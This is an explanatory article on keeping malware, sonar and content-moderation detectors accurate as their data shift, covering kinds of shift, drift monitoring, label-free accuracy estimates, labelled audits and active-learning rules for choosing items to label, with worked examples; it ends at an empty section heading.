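# Retraining Classifiers with Human Labels When the Data Change

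## Why detectors lose accuracy and how human labels restore it

A classifier is a program that learns from human-labelled examples to sort items into classes. Many classifiers serve as detectors, which flag the few harmful items in a large stream of harmless ones. Antivirus firms use detectors to find malicious apps, navies use them to find mines in sonar images, and online platforms run them over posts, payments and conversations with language models. A human operator, such as an analyst, moderator or investigator, reviews the detector's alerts and labels new examples for it.

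New labels matter because a detector reflects the data it was trained on. When attackers rewrite their programs or platforms change their rules, the detector makes new mistakes. The usual remedy is to have operators label some of the new items and then retrain the detector.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier works on features, x, which are the measurable properties of an item. For an Android app, these might be the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. The label, y, is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output, a score f(x) between 0 and 1, agrees with the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. The detector flags an item as harmful when its score reaches a threshold, which whoever runs the detector can change. *Continuous Learning for Android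 Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

The score is in effect an estimate of P(y given x), the probability that an item with these features is harmful. The model contains a summary of which features went with which label in the training data, not a definition of malware or of a mine. Its accuracy is therefore limited by how well those data cover the items it scores.

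Suppose a detector processes 100,000 items a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of the harmful items, so its recall, the share of harmful items caught, is 90%. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless items, a false positive rate of 1%. Operators therefore receive 1,890 alerts, and the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 900 / 1,890, or 48%. Precision is this low despite the 1% false positive rate because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

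The F1 score combines recall and precision in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is nearly useless for this kind of work because a detector that never flagged anything would get 99% of items right, while this one gets 98.9%. All these figures describe the detector alone. Joint performance, the quality of the final decisions that operators and detector produce together, can be better or worse.

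### How quickly accuracy decays

Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one year of Android apps and then ran it on newer ones. Within six months, its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Ordinary updates, including those to harmless apps, cause some of this drop, but malware developers also change their code deliberately to evade detection, and a detector that stays fixed is easier to evade. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, these developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and keep modifying the code until no scanner flags it.

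How quickly detectors lose accuracy varies widely between fields, and between tests within a field. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a filter for toxic comments on older comments and measured a recall of 0.85 on later ones from the same collection. A filter trained on one dataset and tested on another, which people had written to be hard for models, had a recall of only 0.71. The second result reflects deliberate efforts to defeat the filter more than the passage of time.

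Models trained on more recent text can also lose accuracy. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022. Every model's training data ran to 2021 or later, but most models did worse on hateful posts from the later years and better on harmless ones. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that outdated word lists miss new slurs and flag harmless posts.

### Four ways the data can change

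Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it now classifies. Security researchers mostly call it concept drift, whatever the cause. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that inconsistent names made the literature hard to search, and proposed definitions based on probabilities. P(x) describes how often items with given features appear, and P(y) how common each class is. P(y given x) describes how likely each label is to be right for an item with given features, and P(x given y) describes which features the members of a class tend to have. A shift has occurred when the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and use, and the kinds of shift differ in which of these probabilities has changed.

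| Kind | What changes | Malware | Sonar | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays | Harmless apps start to use a new software library | The drone moves from sand to rock | Users discuss a new event in new words |
| Label shift | P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays | An outbreak doubles the share of malicious apps | A shipping lane holds far fewer mines than the training range did | A burst of abuse follows an election |
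| Concept shift | P(y given x) changes | A vendor decides to count adware as malicious | A navy wants wrecks reported as well as mines | A platform bans jokes that it used to allow |
| New class | A kind of item appears that had no label in training | The first ransomware reaches a detector trained on spyware | An enemy lays a new model of mine | A new form of scam appears |

Sonar mine detection is a clear example of covariate shift. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that US Navy mine detectors needed rapid retraining for new terrain, because objects look different against sand, rock or a seabed strewn with debris. A mine on rock is still a mine, so the right answers have not changed. The detector fails because it learned only an approximation of P(y given x), fitted where it had examples, and the new items lie where it had few or none. If P(y given x) stays the same at every point, so does the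 best decision, and the whole loss of accuracy comes from the quality of the approximation. The drawing that Moreno-Torres and colleagues use to illustrate covariate shift is therefore strictly incorrect, because it shows the best possible boundary between the classes moving.

Under label shift, some classes become more common and others less, but the items within each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms remain the same. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used on mail that is only a tenth spam. In the numerical example, suppose that harmful items become ten times rarer, falling from 1,000 a month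 to 100. Recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, because the items in each class look the same as before. But the detector now catches 90 harmful items and raises 999 false alarms, so precision drops from 48% to 8%. The detector still gives the same item the same score as it did last month, so the threshold needs review, even though the operators would say the detector had broken.

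Concept shift is the hardest of the kinds that Moreno-Torres and colleagues define, and a company can cause it by revising its content policy. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform RedNote, assembled 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women and gave each one of four risk levels. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts have a different level, though the posts themselves are the same. A detector that had reproduced the old policy perfectly would now be wrong on one post in five. They built the benchmark to study such changes, so this proportion is not an estimate of the effect of a typical policy revision.

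The posts alone cannot reveal a new policy, so someone has to supply new labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that a change in the concept is external to the learning procedure, and that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between features and labels. Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by classifying each new post by a vote among the most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases, but someone still has to relabel cases in the library when the policy changes.

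A new class does not fit neatly into the notation. If the detector names specific types, the new type had a P(y) of zero in training and the detector has no output for it. If the detector only separates harmful from harmless, it already has the label "harmful", and the new type appears as an unfamiliar region of x. Missing a new threat is the more likely error because most training examples are harmless. Chen and colleagues found that a standard method of learning similarities placed about half the samples of an unseen malware family in or near the harmless region.

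Real changes rarely fit only one row of the table. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, reported on a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software to retrain the Navy's underwater drones. An executive of the contractor described drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that have to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz. The Iranian mines are a new class, and the different seabed probably adds a covariate shift. In malware, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) traces drift to new functions, obfuscation (disguising code so that tools cannot easily read it) and adaptation to new environments, any of which can change the inputs or their relation to the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered simultaneous changes in both parts of the distribution impossible to solve.

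Fresh labels avoid much of this difficulty because retraining on recent, correctly labeled items doesn't require knowing which kind of shift has occurred. Knowing the kind still saves work, since a label shift may need only a new threshold.

### The cycle of work

Teams keep a detector current by repeating a cycle of steps. Someone first has to notice that the data have changed. The team then chooses which new items to label, because the labelling budget (the number of items that operators can label in a period) covers only a small part of the stream. Operators label the chosen items, and the team retrains the detector on old and new labels together. It tests the new version against the old one on items that neither has trained on, and releases the new version if it is better. The team then resumes monitoring, since the data may already be changing again.

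In the Android study, a detector that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average over seven years, while one that received 200 new labels a month missed 9%. Those labels came from antivirus verdicts collected afterwards, not from analysts, so the result assumes that analysts would make no mistakes. Accuracy can recover quickly. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* describes a month in which the detector missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor and F1 fell to 0.83. After some Mecor samples were labelled and added to the training set, F1 was back at 0.94 a month later.

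Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule without checking whether the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared this approach with retraining only when a statistical alarm signals a change. Detectors retrained after alarms were slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule, and both were far more accurate than a detector that was never retrained.

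Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a sonar system with the US Navy off Hawaii in which each round of retraining takes under five minutes. Operators on the ground label a new underwater sound, retrain the model and send the update to a helicopter in flight. The company describes the workflow as "capture, label, retrain and deploy", with no step for testing, and it published no figures for recall or false alarms.

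Retraining on correct labels can make a detector worse. In *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020) simulated missions in which an operator spends about ten seconds labeling each sonar image and the detector retrains every ten images. When the seabed kept changing and the detector retrained on only the last ten images, its average precision fell from 80.5 to 76.5. When the training data also included old images that resembled the current ones, retraining instead raised average precision by 3.8 points.

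### A month with a new attack

Suppose a new type of attack now appears among the 100,000 items the detector checks each month. As before, 1,000 items are harmful, but 300 are of the new type, and the detector catches only 20% of those. It still catches 90% of the other 700.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 900 | 690 (630 old type, 60 new) |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 310 (70 old type, 240 new) |
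| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| Alerts in all | 1,890 | 1,680 |
| Recall | 90% | 69% |
| Precision | 48% | 41% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The detector now misses three times as many attacks, yet the operators have 210 fewer alerts to review that month. Accuracy falls from 98.9% to 98.7%, a drop hardly anyone would notice. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the new attacks, but each percentage point added to the false positive rate means 990 more alerts, and the detector would still have no good way to tell the new attacks from harmless items.

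Human labels would help the detector if operators can find the right items to label. Their alerts include 60 examples of the new type, which they can label correctly if they recognise them as new. The other 240 are among the 98,320 items the detector did not flag. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items, an operator would expect to find two or three examples of the new type.

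## Noticing a shift and deciding whether it matters

Operators will search the unflagged items for a new attack only if they have a reason to. The easiest signals to get are changes in the inputs or in the detector's scores, since neither requires labels. These changes show that the data are different, but not whether the detector now makes more mistakes. Finding that out usually takes labels.

### Changes in the inputs

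A two-sample test checks whether two batches of items differ by more than chance would explain. For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At each value of the feature, it compares the share of old items at or below that value with the same share of new items, and it reports the largest gap. A team can run it every night on every feature.

With 100,000 items in each batch, a gap of about 0.006 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test can therefore detect very small changes among the harmless items, which make up 99% of the stream. But it would probably miss the new attack in the running example, which accounts for only 300 items in 100,000 and can widen the gap by 0.003 at most.

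Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. A domain classifier can detect these. The team labels earlier items "old" and this month's items "new", trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on items left out of training. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. On 1,000 test items, half of them old, guessing gets about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 550 right would be strong evidence of a change. The features the classifier relies on then show where the change lies. Rare attacks are hard to detect this way too. If the new attack were the only difference, even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 50.15% of the time.

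Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level, run once a month on unchanged data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) add in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that batch tests fix the sample size in advance, when nobody knows how much data it will take to detect a given shift. Collecting more data and testing again requires a correction, which makes shifts harder to detect. Sequential tests don't need this correction because their guaranteed limit on false alarms holds however often the team checks.

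A bigger problem is that tests on inputs take no account of the detector. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a feature that is pure noise. If it shifts, the test raises an alarm, but there is no reason to expect the model to get worse. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners rely on such tests because labels arrive late, even though the test results correlate only weakly with losses of performance.

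Two shifts can look alike but affect a model differently. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Monitoring*, describe a web shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave, based on their age and recent page visits. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers get younger and the model still works. If a competitor lures the shop's young customers away, their page visits change and the model's predictions about them become wrong. Without labels, a monitor that relies on changes in the inputs can't distinguish the harmful event from the harmless one.

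Amoukou and colleagues measured how often shifts harm a model. They removed most of the training examples on one side of a feature, trained a model on the rest, and then gradually brought the missing kind of example back. This produced 7,273 shifts across four public datasets, all designed to target a weakness in the model. But a test with access to the true errors detected a rise in the average error in only 17% of the shifts, and a rise in the share of unusually large errors in 41%.

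### Scores and alerts

The detector's output is as easy to monitor as its inputs. A team can run a two-sample test on its scores or count its alerts. Operators already review the alerts, so the team can also measure precision without extra labeling.

In the running example alerts fall from 1,890 to 1,680, which looks like good news. Chance alone would move a count of this size by about 43 in a typical month, so a monitor that reacts to falls as well as rises would notice. Precision also drops. But a month with fewer attacks and a perfectly healthy detector would look the same to the operators:

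| | Ordinary month | New attack | Fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 767 |
| Harmful items caught | 900 | 690 | 690 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 992 |
| Alerts | 1,890 | 1,680 | 1,682 |
| Precision | 48% | 41% | 41% |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 310 | 77 |
| Recall | 90% | 69% | 90% |

The two bad-looking months differ only in the items that nobody reviews. The alert count may not even fall in the month of the new attack. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.2% that month, the 198 extra false alarms would bring the count back to 1,878, even though the detector would be missing more attacks and raising more false alarms.

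### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to get from the detector's confidence to its accuracy. The best known is average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced. Confidence here can be the probability that the detector gives to its own answer, so a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence in "harmless". The method has two steps:

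1. On labelled items from the training period that the detector did not train on, find the threshold t for which the share of items with confidence below t equals the share that the detector got wrong.
2. On the new, unlabelled items, take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

If the detector got 5% of the old items wrong, t is the level that 5% of them fall below. If 12% of the new items fall below t, the estimated accuracy on them is 88%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

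Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled items reveal P(x), but the error rate also depends on P(y given x), which may have changed in any way. In one of their examples, the same old labelled data and new unlabelled data fit both a covariate shift and a label shift, and the classifier's error rate differs between the two. Every estimate made without new labels therefore rests on an assumption about the shift, even if that assumption is unstated.

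Because harmful items are rare, the new attack hardly changes overall accuracy, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would give no warning. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class the model predicts, which makes it possible to estimate recall and F1 as well. On three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, this cut the average error of the recall estimates from 20 percentage points to 15. But recall falls by 21 points in the running example, so an estimate that is off by 15 points on average would still be a poor basis for a decision.

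Confidence-based methods also do worst when the detector has degraded most. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made in changing conditions. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated their error rates on the other 70. Estimates from average thresholded confidence were off by a mean of 27 percentage points, with badly degraded detectors given the same weight as healthy ones. The method mostly underestimated the error, because the detectors' confidence stayed high when they were wrong.

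Their own method was off by only 2 points. It measures how far the detector's outputs have moved from the class shares in the training labels. If 1% of the training items were harmful and the detector now labels 5% of items harmful, the method counts the difference as error. This works as long as the true shares don't change. A real outbreak of malware would look like a failing detector, so the result may not hold in fields where the rate of attacks rises and falls.

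Other methods use a second model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents disagreement between models as a competitive alternative to input tests, which raise false alarms on harmless shifts. Zang and colleagues object that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree when both are wrong. Amoukou and colleagues instead train a model to predict the detector's errors and raise an alarm when the share of items with a high predicted error grows. On census data from other states and later years, their alarm caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this method therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

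### Rejecting single items

Conformal rejection judges one item at a time, unlike the methods so far, which judge a whole batch. It measures how unusual an item is among earlier items of the class that the classifier assigns to it. Transcend, a system for malware classifiers, introduced the approach, and *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presented a faster successor, Transcendent.

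The method needs a measure of strangeness. For a detector that separates the classes with a straight boundary, an item is strange if it lies close to that boundary. The team computes this measure for n calibration items, which are labelled items of the predicted class, and then for the new item. The new item's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as strange) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration items and one of them is at least as strange as the new item. Then p = (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the new item itself, so p is never zero. Barbero and colleagues don't do this, so their version would give 1/99, or about 0.01. If p is below a threshold for the predicted class, the system rejects the detector's answer and sets the item aside for an operator.

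When nothing has changed, p is 0.02 or lower for 2% of items. A team that rejected these would set aside 2,000 of its 100,000 items in an ordinary month, more than all its current alerts. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the kept items while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration items.

Transcendent, which rejects a detector's doubtful classifications and leaves those apps to human operators, was tested with a detector trained on Android apps from 2014 and run on apps from the following four years. Without rejection, F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps that three versions of Transcendent kept, it averaged between 0.76 and 0.95. These scores overstate the improvement a little because they exclude the hardest apps, but the rejections were well chosen. In two of the versions, the detector would have missed every malicious app among those rejected.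 Operators had to label about 26 apps a day, compared with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80. Rejecting apps by thresholds on the detector's own probabilities gave an F1 of only 0.39 to 0.53 on the apps kept.

A rising rejection rate is also a warning about the detector as a whole, and the rejected items are obvious candidates for labelling. The method cannot catch an attack that resembles ordinary harmless items, because such an attack doesn't look unusual. It also can't catch a change of policy, because the items themselves stay the same.

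### The labelled audit

To count misses, somebody has to label unflagged items. In the month of the new attack, 98,320 items go unflagged and 310 of them are harmful. A random sample of 500 contains 1.6 misses on average and has a 21% chance of containing none. A team that drew a sample with none would label 500 items and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

However, many misses score just under the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged items hold 150 of the 310 misses. If operators label 250 items from this group and 250 from the rest, they can expect to find about eight misses, and the chance of finding none falls below one in a thousand.

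This sample is no longer representative. Eight misses in 500 labels is 1.6%, and applying that rate to all 98,320 unflagged items would suggest about 1,570 misses, five times too many. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each miss as 1 divided by the probability that its item was sampled. Operators label one in 20 of the high-scoring items and one in 373 of the others, so a miss counts as 20 in the first group and 373 in the second.

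| Unflagged items | Number | Misses among them | Labels | Misses found, on average | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 5,000 | 150 | 250 | 7.5 | 20 | 150 |
| All others | 93,320 | 160 | 250 | 0.43 | 373 | 160 |
| Total | 98,320 | 310 | 500 | 7.9 | | 310 |

The weighted total is right on average. Combined with the 690 attacks the detector caught, it gives a recall of 690 / 1,000, or 69%. The method works only if every unflagged item has some chance of selection. A team that labelled only the high-scoring group would never learn about the other 160 misses.

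A single audit can still be far off. Eight misses in the higher-scoring group and none in the large group give an estimate of 160 misses in total, but one miss in the large group raises it to 533. Sampling the high scores heavily gives operators five times as many missed attacks to learn from, but the typical error in the total is about 250 misses, no better than with a plain random sample of 500. For a more precise total, the team should move most of its labels to the large group. Using about 90 labels in the higher-scoring group and 410 in the large group would cut the typical error to roughly 210, but operators would then find only three or four misses.

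Unlabelled items can speed up an audit. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a model label many items and corrected its bias with a few true labels. They tested this on images with gradually increasing noise, using one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor that used no labels never did.

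### Shifts in one region of the data

A shift may affect only a small region of the inputs, such as one kind of app or one stretch of seabed, and an average over all inputs will dilute it. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, looked for such shifts with 20 labels per step. They used some of these labels near points where the model had recently made large errors, and the rest in regions that nobody had sampled for a long time, so that no region went unchecked indefinitely. A control chart then tracked the errors on the labelled points and raised an alarm when they grew or became more scattered.

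In simulations where the correct answers changed in 1% of the input space, splitting the labeling budget evenly detected the change 39% sooner on average than random sampling. Small changes still took a long time to detect. In the simplest test, with a fifth of the labels going to neglected regions, detecting a change as large as the normal noise took about 120 steps (2,400 labels), compared with 18 steps for a change three times as large.

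These simulations used models that predict a number, where every label shows the size of the error. A detector's label shows only whether the prediction was right, and most predictions would be right, so the gain could well be smaller. The method also generates new points near the suspicious ones, whereas operators can label only items that arrive. But splitting the labeling budget is easy to apply to a detector. In the running example, the team could divide the unflagged items by app type or source and reserve a few labels for each group.

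### Asking people who know the field

The people who work with the data expect some shifts. A navy knows when its drones move from sand to rock, and a platform knows when its own policy changes, but the engineer on call may not know about either. Leest and colleagues cite interview studies in which engineers complained of alert fatigue and of lacking the domain knowledge to decide when an alert requires action.

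They propose collecting this knowledge in advance. Domain experts describe events that could harm the model, estimate how each would change the inputs, and say how sure they are. For an advertising campaign aimed at young people, an expert might expect the average age of customers to be 18, give or take a year. When an input test later raises an alarm, software calculates how well each scenario explains the new data compared with the training data. It then shows the engineer the likely causes and the responses the experts recommended. A short-lived event may need no retraining, and if an old situation returns, an earlier version of the model may be enough.

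Leest and colleagues tested the matching only on simulated scenarios, where it worked best when the experts' estimates were accurate or the experts had said they were unsure. The matching can identify only events that somebody anticipated, so it suits seasons, campaigns and changes of terrain better than attackers who try to be unpredictable.

### When to retrain

A sensible rule is to let the easily collected signals trigger an audit, and to let the audit trigger retraining. For the retraining decision, Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the current error exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance that the team chose beforehand. The bounds remain valid however often the team checks, and the team sets the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But the current error is averaged over the whole time since release, so a detector that had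 performed well for a long time would take longer to set off the alarm. A team that fears sudden attacks should restart the average regularly.

For a monthly audit, a simple count may be enough. Suppose that in ordinary months the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged items include 50 misses. If the team labels 250 of these items each month, it will find 2.5 misses on average, and six or more in only 4% of months. In the month of the new attack, the chance of finding six or more is 76%. The team could therefore decide in advance to retrain if it finds at least six misses, once operators have labelled enough examples of the new attack to train on. In the lower-scoring group, a single miss among 250 labels occurs in about one ordinary month in eight, so the team should label more items from that group before retraining.

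When the policy changes, the team should start relabelling at once, without waiting for an audit, because the old labels are wrong from a known date. If an audit shows that recall has not fallen and harmful items have only become rarer, a new threshold may be enough.

Teams that already retrain on a schedule should continue. In the malware comparison described earlier, scheduled retraining gave slightly higher accuracy than retraining after alarms, so the rule is best used to start the next retraining early.

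## Choosing which examples people should label

Once a team has decided to retrain, it has to choose which items its operators will label. Suppose that in the running example they can label 500 unflagged items a month, or about one in 200, on top of the alerts they already review. In active learning, an algorithm tries to pick the items whose labels will improve the detector most.

Random sampling is the baseline for comparing other selection rules. It gives each of N items the same chance, n/N, of being among the n that operators label. A random sample resembles the stream it comes from. If many harmless apps switch to a new software library, many of the sampled apps will use it, and the detector will learn about the change. But rare items are just as rare in the sample, so 500 random labels would include only about one example of the new attack.

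### Asking about the doubtful items

Uncertainty sampling spends the labels on items that the detector is least sure about. If p₁ is the probability of the class that the classifier considers most likely and p₂ that of the runner-up, the usual measures are:

- **Least confidence:** 1 − p₁. Operators label the items with the highest values.
- **Margin:** p₁ − p₂. Operators label the items with the lowest values.
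- **Entropy:** −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all classes k. Operators label the items with the highest values.

For a detector with two classes, these measures all rank items in the same order, because each depends only on how far the score is from 0.5. With more classes, they can disagree. An item with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a smaller margin than one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, but the second has higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1.07).

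Suppose four items arrive and operators can label two:

| Score | Detector's answer | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Harmful | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | Harmful | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 0.97 | Harmful | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | Harmless | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Every version of the rule picks the items at 0.52 and 0.61. The item at 0.08 is a new attack, but the detector is 92% confident that it is harmless. The detector is both confident and wrong because the only training examples that resemble this item are harmless. With a third label, the rule would pick this item too, but only because the example has four items. In a real stream, thousands of items could score between 0.08 and 0.92, and the rule would pick those first.

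This happened with Mecor, a ransomware family that the detector in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* missed completely at first. A simpler detector that used uncertainty sampling also missed all of it. Uncertainty sampling never selected a Mecor sample for labelling, and the simpler detector's F1 stayed low for the rest of 2014.

Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on near copies. If an update to a popular app scores 0.5, its 50 regional versions will probably score about 0.5 too, and operators may label all of them.

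### Asking about the unfamiliar items

Coverage rules ignore the scores and look for items unlike anything that already has a label. The best known is CoreSet. It uses φ(x), the list of numbers that a neural network computes for item x just before its final answer. For each unlabelled item x, CoreSet finds the distance to the nearest labelled item z:

D(x) = min over labelled z of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖

CoreSet picks the item with the largest D(x), treats it as labelled, recalculates the distances and picks again. Near copies of a chosen item then have a small D(x), so CoreSet passes over them. It does not use the classifier's scores, so it picks the item at 0.08 first if that item is the farthest from everything labelled.

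The problem with choosing unfamiliar items is that most are harmless. Chen, Ding and Wagner tested a related rule, which picks the apps farthest from every known family. With 200 labels a month, the same type of detector missed 21.7% of malware using this rule and 14.1% using uncertainty sampling.

BADGE combines doubt with variety. It calculates how each item would change the last layer of the network if the detector's own answer were the correct label. For a two-class detector, this change is essentially the vector

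g(x) = (f(x) − ŷ) φ(x)

where ŷ is the detector's answer, 1 or 0. The vector is long if the detector is in doubt, and its direction depends on the item's features. BADGE draws items one at a time, with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest vector already drawn, so similar items rarely end up in the same batch. But a confident mistake has a short vector. The factor f(x) − ŷ has a size of 0.08 for the new attack and 0.48 for the item at 0.52. Other things being equal, the attack has about a thirty-sixth of the chance of selection.

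CLUE is more forgiving. It sorts the unlabelled items into as many clusters as there are labels to spend, in the way that minimises

Σ H(x) ‖φ(x) − μ(x)‖²

where H(x) is the item's entropy and μ(x) the centre of its cluster. Operators then label the item nearest to each centre. The new attack has a weight of 0.40 here, against 1.00 for the item at 0.52. A large group of such attacks could therefore claim a cluster of its own, though a few hundred among 100,000 items might not.

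Adding up several measures is simpler, but the sum can hide a bias. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, rescaled margin, confidence and distance to the nearest labelled app to run from 0 to 1, and ranked apps by

(1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

With two classes, margin and confidence are identical after rescaling, so the sum counts doubt twice and unfamiliarity once. Suppose the new attack in the example is six units from its nearest labelled neighbour, the item at 0.52 is two units from its own, and the other items are one unit from theirs. The sums are then 2.2 for the item at 0.52, 1.6 for the item at 0.61 and 1.2 for the attack, so operators still don't see the attack. If doubt counted only once, the attack would come second.

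### Learning what counts as similar

All distance rules depend on where the network places a new attack. If it places the attack among harmless items, the distance is small and the rule fails. Chen, Ding and Wagner therefore changed how the network learns distances. Their detector contains an encoder, a network that turns each app into a point in space. They trained it by contrastive learning, which pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart. For two apps at distance d, and a fixed margin m, training penalises:

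- d itself, if both apps belong to the same malware family
- any excess of d over m, if both are harmless, or both are malicious but from different families
- any shortfall of d below 2m, if one is harmless and the other malicious

Earlier contrastive methods treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and a harmless app. They did not draw a new family towards the known ones, which is why many of its samples ended up near harmless apps. The rule for different families helps the encoder learn what malware has in common.

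The same penalties serve to choose apps for labelling. The selection rule, called pseudo-loss, treats the detector's answer for a new app as the true label and compares the app with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It adds up:

- the average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours that have the predicted label
- the average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours that have the other label
- a multiple of −log p₁, which is ordinary uncertainty

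Suppose the detector classifies an app as harmless, and its harmless neighbours are 1.4 away and its malicious neighbours 1.2, in units of m. The first two terms then add up to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. An app surrounded only by harmless neighbours less than 1 away gets zero. The rule can therefore select an app with a score of 0.08 if the encoder has placed it between the harmless and malicious groups. An attack that the encoder places in the middle of the harmless apps would still not be selected.

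With 200 labels a month, the method missed 9.4% of malware between July 2013 and December 2018, while the best earlier method, a linear detector with uncertainty sampling, missed 14.1%. The new method also had a lower false positive rate, 0.48% compared with 0.86%. The new encoder with plain uncertainty sampling missed 11.9%, so about half of the reduction in misses came from the selection rule. The method also selected Mecor samples in the month the family caused the most misses, which explains the quick recovery. However, 200 labels covered about 4% of a month's apps, a much larger share than the 0.5% that 500 labels cover in the running example.

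On apps from 2019 to 2021, the same method with the same budget missed 27.7%, still much better than the linear detector's 40.3%. Choosing apps by a conformal measure of strangeness, with the same encoder, gave almost the same F1 (80.3% against 80.5%), so the encoder seems to have mattered more than the selection rule on this dataset.

### How the method did on other data

Later tests were much less favourable. *CITADEL* reports that, with 400 labels a month, the method had an F1 of 92.4% on the seven-year dataset and 43% on a twelve-year one. The longer dataset, which Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LAMDA*, holds about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015.

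The retrained detector's main problem was false alarms. On the longer dataset, it missed only 2.5% of malware but flagged 89.8% of harmless apps. Without retraining, it had missed 83.5% of malware and flagged 1.7% of harmless apps. Judging by the yearly counts of malicious and harmless apps, flagging every app would have given an average F1 of about 48%, which is higher than the retrained detector's.

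The collapse can't be blamed on the selection rule or the longer period alone. Two simpler detectors that used uncertainty sampling collapsed in the same way, with false positive rates of about 92%, and the datasets also differ in composition. Malware makes up 10% of the seven-year dataset and 37% of the longer one, where its share falls to less than 2% in 2024. CITADEL's own system avoided the collapse, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and an F1 of 77.7%, but it also learns from unlabelled apps, so its success is weak evidence for its selection rule.

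Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test in *HYDRA* that kept the share of malware at about one app in ten. With 200 labels a month, the method missed about 36% of malware in 2013–2015 and 37% in 2017–2022. Teams promoting rival methods ran both retests, and they may not have tuned this one as carefully as their own. Even so, a team using the method should not plan on missing only 9% of malware.

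### Labelling what a drift detector flags

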